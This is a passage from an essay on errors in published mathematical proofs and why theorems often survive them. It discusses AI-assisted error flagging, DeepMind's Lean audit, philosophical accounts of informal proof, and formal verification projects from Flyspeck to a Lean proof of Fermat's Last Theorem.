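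Selective checking is a sensible use of limited time, because an expert knows where proofs in the field usually go wrong, and a false theorem will often conflict with something the expert already knows. But it works badly when the mistake is in a step that looks routine. Wantzel had called his false inequality easy to check, and Dulac's step from an expansion to a function had looked safe for decades. A referee who trusted familiar arguments would probably have accepted both.

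Readers have even less reason to check a proof line by line after it is published. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Even if a hundred papers cite a theorem, their authors may all have trusted the same referee instead of checking the proof themselves.

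### Checking papers with AI

AI systems have made it much easier to check a proof for mistakes. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, used AI over a few months to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself.

One of the papers was his own, published with Ramón Ruiz-Medina in *Semigroup Forum* in 2023. It contained a calculation he had wondered about for some time. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of one theorem described certain kernels incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to hold with the correct description. Ruiz-Medina had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. For some of the other papers, the AI produced counterexamples to the theorems as stated.

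Castillo-Ramirez values the method because a flag is quick to check. If someone claims that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper might take weeks. The result is encouraging about the flags' reliability, but five is a small sample. An AI whose flags were wrong a third of the time would still have a 13% chance of getting the first five right.

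Castillo-Ramirez's results do not give an error rate. He chose papers that interested him, including one he already suspected, and he points out that he does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the others. Five flagged papers out of a few dozen would be around 10 or 15%, but that is only the share of one person's reading list in which this AI found mistakes. The true share of those papers with mistakes could be much higher.

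Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran a similar analysis on over 65,000 papers from an online archive of preprints. The AI system reported errors in 6.1% of papers in category theory, 11.4% in dynamical systems, and 3.6% in a partial sample from geometric topology. It also reported errors in seven papers by Euler. The large sample removes most of the uncertainty due to chance, but not the uncertainty about the system's accuracy. A field may have a low rate because its authors are careful or because the system is worse at checking its proofs. Papers in geometric topology, for example, often rely on pictures. Mathematicians would have to check a sample from each field by hand to separate these explanations.

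### DeepMind's Formal Papers

In December 2026, Google DeepMind released *Formal Papers*, an audit that uses the proof assistant Lean as well as AI. It contains Lean versions of research papers in mathematics and computer science, and the company's Gemini 4 model wrote nearly all of these versions. The proofs cannot contain "sorry", a command that lets a Lean user skip a proof. If a paper relies on a known theorem that nobody has yet proved in Lean, the AI adds the theorem as an axiom, which the project calls a megatheorem.

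Sometimes the AI cannot prove a statement from the paper and looks for a counterexample instead. If Lean accepts the counterexample and the statement is one of the paper's main claims, the entry gets a section headed "Refuted Key Results".

Published counts of the papers Google DeepMind has formalized differ a little. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) cites a survey by Vibe Math Lab that found 27,939 papers on December 5. Miho's *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, on the Czech technology site Root.cz, gives 25,031. Noles's *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code* reports that 1,109 papers have a section of refuted results, about 4% of either total. The share is 2.1% for mathematics and 5.9% for computer science. If every paper belongs to one of these two fields, about 300 of the 1,109 are in mathematics.

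The flags vary greatly in how much they would matter if correct. The table lists three described in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), by miho and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

| Paper | The AI's objection | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| On ergodic theorems, in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics*, 2025 | Averages that should approach 1 have a real part that stays at ½ | The AI proposes one, but not for several other problems it reports |
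| On computational complexity, at the ICALP conference, 2026 | A rule that should make a proof system stronger already follows from the old rules | None; the objection affects three claims |
| On Bayesian learning | Several theorems assume that a loss function reaches its minimum | The AI adds a condition and proves the corrected theorems |

The function e⁻ˣ illustrates the objection to the third paper. It gets as close to 0 as one likes as x increases, but it never equals 0, so it has no minimum. An author who writes "let x be the point where the loss is smallest" assumes that such a point exists. In many applications it does, and the author may have thought this too obvious to mention.

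In such cases it is not clear whether the paper is wrong or the AI has read it too literally. Google DeepMind warns that a mismatch between a paper and its Lean version does not prove that the paper contains an error. The AI may have mistranslated the theorem, overlooked a condition stated elsewhere or missed a convention that specialists take for granted. According to miho, the AI may also have used an outdated version of the paper, and about 75% of the entries carry lesser remarks, such as notes on differences in wording. If the AI misstates a megatheorem so that it becomes false, a refutation that relies on it is worthless even though Lean accepts it.

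Nobody has yet sorted the 1,109 flags into real errors and misreadings. 新智元 found that the project's records mark the entries as reviewed by an AI agent and the authors as not contacted. If the AI misread the main result of just one mathematics paper in 50 as a false statement, those misreadings alone would produce nearly all the flags in mathematics.

The 2.1% could also be far too low, because the audit was designed to find false results rather than faulty proofs. If a theorem is true but its published proof is wrong, the AI can prove the theorem another way, and the paper is not flagged for a false result. Most of the errors Bergman found in his reviews were in proofs of results that he did not report as incorrect. The audit's figure is therefore more comparable to his 11 papers out of 84 than to the 28, though it covers only key results.

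The collection is also not a random sample of published mathematics. According to Noles, 94% of the papers date from 2020 or later, and of the 42 repositories that sort them by period, 19 don't contain any papers yet. The collection includes preprints that no referee has seen. It leaves out papers that the AI tried and failed to put into Lean, and we do not know whether those contain more errors than the rest.

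Mathematicians could use the audit to estimate how often published proofs are wrong by checking two random samples, one of flagged papers and one of unflagged papers. The flagged sample would show how many flags are real, and checking it would be fairly quick because each flag comes with a specific counterexample. The unflagged sample would show how many errors the audit missed, but people would have to read whole proofs line by line.

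## Why do theorems usually survive when their proofs fail?

Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and each step has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The probability that the whole proof is correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2020) does a similar calculation with a 1% chance of error at each step. A 100-step proof then has about a 37% chance of being correct, and a 400-step proof less than 2%. Each earlier theorem the proof cites adds the risk that its own proof is wrong.

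Published theorems seem to do better than this. Bergman reported errors in 28 of 84 papers but false results in only 11, so 87% of the papers had no reported false result. In 17 of the 28 papers with errors (about 60%), only a proof was at fault. This modest majority may be an overestimate, because Bergman might not have known that some badly proved results were also false.

Mistakes also cluster, which the calculation ignores. If ten proofs contain ten mistakes, all made by one careless author in the same proof, then the other nine proofs are correct. Clustering can explain why fewer proofs are wrong than the calculation predicts, but not why a theorem is so often true when its proof is wrong.

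### Does an informal proof point to a formal one?

According to a common view, an informal proof is correct if experts could turn it into a formal one. In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Hamami (2019) traces this view to Saunders Mac Lane and to Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under one name. Mac Lane described a proof as a sketch with enough detail for a "routine translation" into formal language. In 2004, the philosopher Jody Azzouni proposed a looser version, in which a proof only has to convince other mathematicians that a formal proof exists. Azzouni used this to explain why mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are correct.

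Hamami describes how a reader might get from one kind of proof to the other. A reader who does not see why a step follows looks for smaller steps in between, stopping when each one follows from a rule the reader already knows. Students start with basic rules of logic and learn more over time. Someone who has proved that only even numbers have even squares can then go straight from "a² is even" to "a is even", as Hardy and Wright do.

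This account plausibly explains how experts check a correct proof without writing thousands of formal lines, but not how a theorem survives a flawed one. Nobody can translate Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem into a formal proof, because his two color swaps can interfere with each other. DeDeo and Duede distinguish two claims: that a theorem has some formal proof, and that it has a formal proof that follows the informal argument. For Kempe, only the first is true. But the first is true of every provable theorem, however bad the argument for it, so it doesn't explain why bad arguments so often have true conclusions.

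*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) discusses a further objection, which Fenner Tanswell raised in 2015. Mathematicians can usually formalize an informal proof in many ways, even in different formal systems, so it is hard to say which formal proof it indicates. Avigad thinks that having many possible formalizations is an advantage, because if one fails, another may still prove the theorem.

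### Writing proofs so that others can fix them

Avigad accepts the formal standard and asks how fallible people manage to meet it. He argues that mathematicians write in ways that limit how much a reader has to check, make mistakes easy to spot, and leave several ways to reach the same conclusion.

Experts spot many mistakes by trying examples. Suppose a proof about groups uses the rule (ab)² = a²b², which is correct for ordinary numbers. A reader can test it on a row of three cards. Let a swap the first two cards and b swap the last two. Doing either swap twice changes nothing, so a²b² leaves the cards as they were. But (ab)² means doing a, then b, then a, then b, which leaves the cards out of order. The rule is false for this group, and the reader has found the mistake without checking the rest of the proof.

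Authors also tend to state lemmas more generally than they need to, which makes a counterexample easier to find. Avigad points out that a lemma may be false in general but true in the case the proof uses. For example, Euler's missing step is false for some pairs of numbers but true for the coprime pairs he needed.

A third habit is to divide a proof into lemmas. The rest of the argument then depends on what a lemma states, not on its proof, so a new proof of the same lemma repairs the whole argument. Taylor and Wiles replaced the argument for the bound on the Selmer group and could keep the parts of Wiles's proof that relied on that bound.

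If mathematicians can fix nine out of ten mistakes in this way, without changing anything else, the chance of a mistake they cannot fix drops to 1 in 10,000 per step. A proof of 1,000 steps then avoids such mistakes with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

The weakness is the assumption that nine out of ten mistakes are fixable. Avigad describes these habits but does not measure how well they work. Lamé's proof also had a clearly separable assumption, unique factorization, but he could not replace it because it was false. Dividing mathematics into parts can also spread a mistake, since people can cite a theorem without reading its proof, as mathematicians did with Roos's theorem for 41 years.

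### Testing theorems by using them

Mathematicians keep checking a proof after it is published. The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which the proof is only one step. An author explains the idea to colleagues and writes it up if the colleagues find it interesting and believable. Referees and reviewers then read it, and later other mathematicians put the proof into their own words, generalize the theorem, find new proofs and use it in other fields. They were arguing against formal verification of software, whose proofs they thought could never go through such a process. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), which cites their paper, calls automated proof-solving "the same old dead end".

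One of their examples shows both the value and the limits of a second proof. An American and a Japanese group of topologists had announced contradictory results about a homotopy group, an algebraic object that records the different ways a sphere can map into a space. At least one group had to be wrong, but when they exchanged proofs, neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof supporting the American result, and the Japanese group reconsidered. The third proof was useful evidence only to the extent that the third group was unlikely to repeat any mistakes the Americans had made.

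Using a theorem tests it in a similar way. Suppose a false theorem has a 10% chance of causing a visible contradiction each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through 20 independent uses is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But uses are often alike. Most people who relied on Roos's theorem worked with categories that satisfied the condition he had left out, so their successful applications were good evidence for the corrected theorem but little evidence that the original held for other categories.

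Many theorems never get such a test. De Millo and colleagues cite Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, and add that most are ignored. The social process therefore explains the survival of famous theorems better than that of minor lemmas.

Hamami (2020), in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, argues more generally that mathematicians correct themselves. If a proof is repairable and the people checking it are competent, enough rounds of checking and correcting will eventually produce a correct proof. This is convincing if the proof is repairable, but why proofs are repairable is what needs explaining here. The argument also puts no limit on how long the correction takes. Hamami thinks mistakes rarely escape intensive scrutiny, and can think of only one that did, Kempe's. But Dulac's gap lasted 58 years and Plemelj's false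 theorem lasted 81.

### Trusting ideas more than texts

The topologist William Thurston went further than the three computer scientists. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he wrote that mathematical knowledge exists mainly in the minds of the people working on a subject, and that documents only support it. As a graduate student, he found that specialists knew which published theorems were false and could explain results that nobody had written down. He thought that mathematicians are not very good at checking the formal correctness of proofs but are good at noticing weak points, and that their theorems are reliable because they think critically about the ideas.

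If this is right, a theorem can survive because the idea behind it is sound and only the written version is faulty. Thurston's example was Wiles's proof, which experts quickly came to believe was "basically correct" before they could check the details. They were right about the theorem and most of the strategy. But they had also accepted a construction that did not work, and their confidence in the ideas did not help Wiles replace it.

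Thurston was answering an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that warned against speculative mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was also defending his own work, because Jaffe and Quinn had used as an example his geometrization theorem, whose proof he never fully published. Jaffe and Quinn (1994) replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that the goal was still a proof in the written record. Their concern is reasonable, because people outside the group of specialists cannot consult its shared knowledge, which can disappear when the specialists retire.

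### What authors know before they have a proof

Authors often believe a theorem for reasons that they leave out of its proof. Before spending months trying to prove a statement, a mathematician has usually tried examples, proved special cases and compared it with similar theorems. Weatherall and Wolfson repeat a joke that the topologist Solomon Lefschetz "never stated a false theorem nor gave a correct proof". The joke makes sense only if Lefschetz had good evidence for his theorems apart from his published proofs.

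Mathematicians' skill at choosing true statements to prove could alone explain most of the survival rate. Suppose they try to prove 100 statements, of which 90 are true. They prove 60 of the true ones correctly and publish flawed proofs of the other 30 and of all ten false ones. Of the 40 statements with flawed proofs, 30 are true, so 75% of these theorems survive, although the flawed proofs contributed nothing and nobody has repaired them.

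This explanation is hard to test, because authors seldom record their other reasons, and once a theorem has a correct proof it is tempting to assume they understood it all along. Their reasons can also be bad. Cauchy checked unique factorization for several small exponents and wrongly expected it to hold for large ones. Examples are good evidence only if the cases an author can work out resemble the rest. Voevodsky kept believing his theorem about ∞-groupoids for 15 years after Simpson published a counterexample.

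### Theorems that survive by changing

Some theorems survive because mathematicians change them. Euler's formula V − E + F = 2 relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the formula fails for a square picture frame with mitered corners, which has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, because 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. De Millo and colleagues, following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, note that mathematicians kept reformulating the theorem for almost two hundred years. The original formula is correct for solids without holes or dents, and a more general version allows for holes.

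The theorem survived only if we count the new version as the same theorem. The same goes for Roos's and Plemelj's theorems, which are true with an extra condition. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) calls mathematics robust because mathematicians refine their definitions and theorems over many years. That may be true of mathematics as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who relied on the original statement in a case the corrected version excludes.

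Sometimes the theorem fails but the work is still valuable. In the papers that founded algebraic topology, Henri Poincaré claimed that a certain calculation, which roughly counts the holes in a space, is enough to recognize a three-dimensional sphere. He later found a counterexample. His corrected question became the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–03. Weatherall and Wolfson use cases like this to argue that a proof's value lies in the process of developing and checking arguments, not in its correctness or the final result. This is a good defense of Poincaré's work, but it gives no reason to believe a theorem whose proof has a gap. Weatherall and Wolfson agree that an incorrect proof cannot justify a theorem by itself.

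### When informal trust fails

Authors leave some gaps on purpose. Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, distinguishes steps the author has worked out but not written down from steps no mathematician has worked out. If everyone assumes that someone could fill a gap, the assumption may go untested for decades. Andersen's (2020) interviews suggest that referees limit some kinds of intentional gaps. But experts can misjudge how much is missing. Some had refused to call the quasithin case a gap, though filling it took more than 1,200 pages.

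The philosopher Silvia De Toffoli uses the term "simil-proof" for an argument that looks like a proof to competent readers but may be wrong. In *A Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (2021), she holds that mathematicians who can explain and defend such an argument can be justified in believing its conclusion. On this account, readers in the 1880s could have been justified in believing the four-color theorem because of Kempe's proof, and readers of Plemelj's proof could have been equally justified in believing his theorem, which was false. Such justification therefore does not explain why only the four-color theorem survived.

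Informal trust failed most clearly in the later Italian school of algebraic geometry. From the late nineteenth century, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and others relied heavily on geometric intuition to study algebraic surfaces, which are defined by polynomial equations. Many of their results were right, including most of their classification of surfaces, which Kunihiko Kodaira and others proved again with modern methods.

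The school's later results were less reliable. In 1946 Francesco Severi published a supposed proof that a surface of degree 6 has at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. In 1996 Wolf Barth constructed a surface of degree 6 with 65 nodes. Severi also claimed that the points on a surface, grouped in a certain way, always form a finite-dimensional family. David Mumford disproved this in 1968. Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, became dissatisfied with the school's proofs while writing a survey in the 1930s and later rebuilt much of the subject using algebra.

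The Italian geometers had the experience, shared knowledge and record of correct results that Thurston's account relies on. But they also shared intuitions, especially about which special cases they could safely ignore. Agreement within such a group adds little independent evidence.

### What depends on people and what on the mathematics

A theorem may be true even if its proof contains a mistake, its author is unknown, and nobody works in the field. There may be another way to prove it, or a lemma that is false in general may be true in the one case the proof needs. These possibilities depend only on the mathematics. Euler's missing lemma was true before anyone proved it, and Lamé's assumption was false regardless of anyone's expertise.

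How often flawed proofs have true conclusions depends partly on which statements authors try to prove and how well they test them first. Authors also decide whether to divide a proof into lemmas that others can replace. Whether anyone notices a mistake and finds a way to fix it or avoid it depends on the community, which has to care about the theorem, use it in varied ways and include people willing to disagree. Nobody has done any of this for the imaginary manuscript, so the survival record of published theorems gives us little reason to trust it, even if it reads just like a paper by Wiles.

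## What has computer checking found in proofs that mathematicians had accepted?

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof, including familiar-looking ones that a referee might skip. Since the early 2000s, mathematicians and AI systems have used proof assistants to check proofs that experts had already accepted. The six projects below found hundreds of small errors and three gaps that took real work to repair. None of the six main theorems turned out to be false.

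### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a pyramid of cannonballs, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. It combined a long text with computer programs that listed the arrangements of neighboring balls that might give a counterexample, ruled them out one at a time, and proved about a thousand inequalities. Hales's programs had more than 50,000 lines. Ferguson repeated many of the calculations with separate programs of 137,000 lines.

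Twelve referees worked on the papers for years, mostly through a seminar in Budapest. Every specific claim they checked was essentially correct, and they became strongly convinced that the approach worked, but they could not check every step. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that they became exhausted and quit. The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission, without complete certification. Hales had announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, in January 2003, partly out of frustration with the delay.

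Flyspeck formalized a more detailed version of the 1998 proof, called the blueprint, which Hales wrote first and kept revising with his collaborators as they wrote the formal proof. The early drafts grew to nearly 600 pages, and Hales feared they would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a simpler way of dividing the space around the balls into cells, and Hales rebuilt the proof on it. The team, based mainly in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi, finished in 2014 after about 20 work-years. Checking the inequalities alone takes about 5,000 hours of processor time.

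The most serious flaw was in a part of the 1998 proof called the main estimate. The proof marks the directions of nearby balls as points on a sphere and joins some of them, which divides the sphere into regions. The estimate is easier if the boundary of every region is a single closed loop, but some regions have islands inside them. The original proof slides an island across the sphere until it can be joined to something else. Hales and Ferguson had not considered that a ball hidden behind one of the joining lines might block this movement, because the centers of two balls of radius 1 must stay at least 2 apart.

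Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, prove that this never happens. If a line hides one ball from the other, the two points it joins must be more than 2.91 apart. A line that long belongs to a special kind of region, whose geometry keeps the two balls from touching. The original claim was correct, but the missing argument takes about 13 pages. The gap was found during work on the blueprint, when the formalization of the text had barely begun.

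The same paper lists the other errors its authors had found. Most are slips, such as 0.2274 for 0.02274, or the definition of two constants that was left out of the published version. A few are mathematical. One lemma wrongly claimed that a bound for each half of a region followed directly from an earlier theorem, and the repair needed several new computer calculations.

The list of possible counterexamples also had errors, but they were harmless. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow's formal check in Isabelle showed that at most 2,771 of its 5,128 entries were needed. The rest were duplicates or did not meet the conditions, and they only added cases to rule out. A missing entry could have hidden a real counterexample, but none was missing. The referees had only glanced at the 2,000 lines of Java that produced the list.

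Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, the project's official account, that they corrected hundreds of small errors. Some of these may have been in the blueprint rather than the 1998 papers. They also say that they cannot vouch for the original proof or its programs, because the formal proof follows the blueprint.

Kepler's claim did not change. The formal version says that for every arrangement of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that any sphere of radius r ≥ 1 around a fixed point contains at most

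πr³/√18 + cr²

of their centers. As r grows, the second term becomes negligible beside the first, which is the number of balls that the cannonball arrangement would fit. One join in the proof still depends on a person. Bauer and Nipkow's result is in Isabelle and the main proof is in HOL Light, so someone translated the statement by hand. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

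### The four-color theorem and liquid vector spaces

The Flyspeck team borrowed an idea from Georges Gonthier's formal proof of the four-color theorem. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof had made some mathematicians uneasy because nobody could check the computer's work by hand. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof with a program of fewer than 3,000 lines. Gonthier started from that version and finished his formal proof in 2005, in about 60,000 lines of Rocq.

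Gonthier checked the 1997 proof of the four-color theorem by computer and reported no serious flaw. The main difficulty was formalizing arguments that relied on pictures. A person can see that a ring of countries separates the inside from the outside, as Kempe's argument requires, but a proof assistant needs a definition of "inside". Gonthier replaced each map with a hypermap, a finite set of corners with three permutations. One moves from a corner to the next corner of the same country, another to the next corner at the same meeting point, and the third across a border. Statements about maps then become statements about permutations, which a computer handles easily.

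In December 2020, Scholze asked for a formal proof of one of his theorems. He and Dustin Clausen were developing condensed mathematics, which aims to replace the usual foundations of topology with ones that work better with algebra. The theory uses liquid vector spaces to do analysis with real numbers, and the theorem is that certain groups, which measure how far these spaces are from behaving well algebraically, are zero. Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem, but he still had slight doubts about the proof. He suspected nobody else had gone through the details, and the study groups he knew of had stopped before reaching them.

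Johan Commelin led the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which took up the challenge in Lean. By the end of May 2021 the team had formalized the technical result that worried Scholze most, and in July 2022 it finished the whole theorem. Scholze reported that his proof was correct apart from the usual slight imprecisions. The project also simplified the proof. The original argument used the Breen–Deligne resolution, which was known to exist but hard to write down. Commelin found that a simpler, explicit construction was enough.

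The formal proof removed Scholze's doubts, and explaining each step helped him see more clearly why the argument worked. His doubts had been reasonable, because the main evidence for the theorem before the project was his own confidence in a difficult argument, and similar confidence had misled Voevodsky.

### A gap in a recent paper on geometry

Sébastien Gouëzel found a more serious problem while building an Isabelle library about hyperbolic spaces, which branch out roughly as trees do. The Morse lemma is about paths in these spaces where no part is more than λ times as long as it needs to be, apart from a fixed allowance. It says that such a path stays within a certain distance of the shortest route, however far apart its endpoints are.

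This is false on a flat plane. If you walk along the two equal sides of a right triangle, no part of your route is more than √2 times as long as the straight line between its ends. But the corner is farther from the direct route in larger triangles, so no fixed bound on that distance works for every triangle.

In 2013 Vladimir Shchur published a version of the Morse lemma with a bound that grows like λ², the best possible rate. Gouëzel noticed a gap in the proof. He and Shchur repaired it together and published the result in 2019 as *A corrected quantitative version of the Morse lemma*, with a formal proof in Isabelle. Shchur's main theorem was correct.

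This case is closer to ordinary mathematics than the others. The theorem wasn't famous, the paper was recent, and neither its author nor its referees had raised any doubts. Gouëzel came across the gap while building the library.

### Buzzard's project and a misquoted theorem

In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, began a five-year project to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) said that everyone knows the proof is fine. He wanted to test Lean, add modern number theory to it and let readers explore the proof interactively. Part of him wanted to check that everything was in order.

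A full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, including everything it depends on, takes 2,000 to 3,000 pages. Buzzard therefore promised only to derive the theorem from results known by the end of the 1980s, using a more modern argument than Wiles's. By April 2026 he had gone through this derivation on paper, except for one major theorem he still planned to lecture on, and had seen nothing that particularly worried him.

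But some of the older literature did need repair. In the abstract of his talk *Formalizing Fermat*, Buzzard (2025) mentions "old mathematics which we've poked holes in" as an unexpected consequence of the work. The best-known hole is in a 1965 paper by Norbert Roby. Antoine Chambert-Loir found it in late 2024 while he and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were formalizing the theory of divided powers.

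Divided powers are a substitute for the expressions xⁿ/n!, which often arise in calculus. Integrating x gives x²/2, and integrating again gives x³/6. But in arithmetic modulo 3, 6 is zero, so dividing by it is impossible. Crystalline cohomology, which uses a kind of calculus to study equations modulo a prime, still needs something that behaves like x³/6.

The solution is to introduce new symbols, in the simplest case T⁽¹⁾, T⁽²⁾, T⁽³⁾ and so on, where T⁽ⁿ⁾ stands for Tⁿ/n!. The symbols multiply as these fractions ordinarily do. For example, T · T is twice T²/2, so T⁽¹⁾ · T⁽¹⁾ = 2T⁽²⁾. The rules involve no division, so they make sense modulo 3 or any other number.

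The general construction starts from a number system R and a module M, a collection of objects that one can add together and multiply by elements of R. It produces a larger system, Γ(R, M). By Roby's theorem, one can also take divided powers inside Γ(R, M), for example of T⁽¹⁾ + T⁽²⁾. There is only one possible answer in each case, but it is hard to prove that an answer exists, because the same element can be written in many ways that must all give the same result.

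Roby's mistake was in a lemma about replacing R with another number system S. The notation S ⊗ M means M with its multipliers extended from R to S. In an earlier paper, Roby had proved that

S ⊗ Γ(R, M) is the same as Γ(S, S ⊗ M).

When he used this result in 1965, he left out part of the right-hand side and claimed that

S ⊗ Γ(R, M) is the same as Γ(S, M).

He then used the false version to carry divided powers from Γ(R, M) over to Γ(S, M).

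For example, let R be the real numbers, and let S and M both be the complex numbers. The degree 1 elements of Γ(R, M) form a copy of M, which has dimension 2 over the real numbers because every complex number combines 1 and i. Extending the multipliers to the complex numbers keeps the dimension at 2, so the left-hand side has dimension 2 in degree 1. But in Γ(S, M) the multipliers are complex from the start, so the degree 1 part has dimension 1 and the two sides cannot be the same.

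Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, describe a sound argument that keeps Roby's main idea of starting where division is possible:

1. Replace R with a system S of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, chosen so that R is a simplified version of S. Replace M with a module L over S that has a basis, chosen so that M is a simplified version of L.
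2. Allow fractions of elements of S. Division by n! is now possible, so xⁿ/n! gives divided powers directly.
3. Show that Γ(S, L) sits inside the system with fractions, and that taking divided powers of its elements never leads outside it.
4. Return to R and then to M. At each stage some elements become zero, and one has to check that the divided powers are compatible with this.

Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had sketched an argument along these lines in an appendix to their 1978 book on crystalline cohomology. So a sound proof had been available for more than 45 years when Chambert-Loir found the error, and Roby's theorem did not change.

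The two mathematicians had first formalized the basic theory in *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (2025). By December 2025, their work on Roby's theorem had added about 10,500 lines and was still unfinished. They had formalized the repaired argument except for one result, about bases, which they temporarily assumed as an axiom.

Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández count crystalline cohomology among the tools behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A reader who traced the proof's references back to Roby's 1965 paper would therefore have reached an invalid step. Number theorists had used crystalline cohomology for decades without running into a contradiction, which was good evidence that Roby's theorem was true. But this didn't help them find the mistake in his proof, because a true theorem doesn't lead to contradictions even if its proof is wrong.

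### Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In April 2026 Buzzard doubted that AI could soon formalize the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and said he could not really see a path to a complete formal proof by 2029. Autoformalization had earlier succeeded with objects that were easy to define, but this proof needs many that are not. When he asked an AI system to define one of them, a Hilbert modular form, its third attempt was only nearly right. He challenged AI developers to formalize Mazur's theorem on elliptic curves, whose proof is a 150-page paper from 1977.

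Anthropic's AI, Claude, finished one that August. The company had wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on the problem. At first, groups of Claude agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They did better on Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University that keeps a shared map of which statements depend on which. An agent could prove one statement by assuming the statements it depended on, while other agents worked on those.

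According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the successful run lasted from August 7 to August 17. People suggested priorities and offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The final proof has 29,511 theorems and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic later rebuilt it as a single project, and two outside checking programs accepted it.

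The proof follows a 1995 account by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor of the argument by Wiles and Taylor, so it includes the repair described earlier. The agents proved that the auxiliary primes exist on the first day and the switch from 3 to 5 on the second. They finished the part of Mazur's theorem that the argument needs on the fifth day. In the last minute of the run, they completed the proofs of Ribet's theorem and of R = T, the step for which Wiles had lacked a bound in 1993.

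Anthropic says the agents produced about six billion tokens, or short pieces of text. In an online discussion started by jlebar (2026), one commenter estimated that this much output would cost $300,000 at the company's prices, not counting the text the agents had to read. Commenters also quote Buzzard as wondering whether Anthropic had spent more than the £1 million he had for his five-year project.

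### False statements that the agents caught

The agents wrote thousands of intermediate statements, and some were false. Other agents usually checked a statement before work on its proof began, and Anthropic says this caught several false ones.

One mistake concerned power series. An agent planned a proof on the assumption that the coefficients of certain series have bounded denominators, meaning that a single whole number could clear them all. Another agent objected. In simplified form, the counterexample is

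q/(p + q) = q/p − q²/p² + q³/p³ − ···,

where p is a prime. The denominators are p, p², p³ and so on, so no single number clears them. The first agent agreed and dropped its plan, noting that the statement it wanted to prove might still be true.

On the last day, one agent approved a lemma by arguing that a certain case was fine. A second agent worked out that case and found a counterexample. About an hour and a half before the end, an agent realized that it had approved another false statement. It had assumed that if r times one map equals r times another, then the maps are equal. On a clock, 2 × 1 and 2 × 7 both give 2 o'clock, although 1 and 7 are different. Points on an elliptic curve can behave the same way. The assumption would have been correct if the maps had to respect addition, but the statement did not require this.

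The kernel would not have accepted a proof of any of these statements, so they could not have made the final theorem false. But they could have wasted a lot of work, because an agent might have spent hours trying to prove a false lemma or built a branch of the proof on one before anyone noticed.

### Did Claude find flaws in the original papers?

Anthropic's timeline does not report any errors in proofs that mathematicians had accepted. On the eighth day, an agent's calculation contradicted a proposition in Ribet's 1990 paper, but the agent checked again and found that the mistake was its own. In a blog post quoted in the discussion started by jlebar, Buzzard says that, as he understands it, the formal proof faithfully follows the early literature and adds nothing to it.

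This is only weak evidence that the papers are free of errors. The timeline is a selection of excerpts, and Anthropic removed the agents' notes from the files before publishing them. An agent that found a misprint or a small gap could have corrected it and moved on. The agents also proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet, and Langlands and Tunnell only in the cases they needed, so they would not have found a mistake in another case.

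The result for Fermat's Last Theorem itself is much stronger. The formal proof relies on no unchecked results from the literature, so an error like Roby's in a cited paper can no longer affect the theorem.

### What Buzzard thinks the formal proof does not do

Buzzard called the proof an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" in a statement to Anthropic. He expects similar techniques to find errors in existing mathematics, reduce the work of referees and make proofs written by AI easier to check. In *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, he noted that Fermat's Last Theorem was the only theorem still without a formal proof on Wiedijk's list of 100, which people had used as a benchmark for 20 years.

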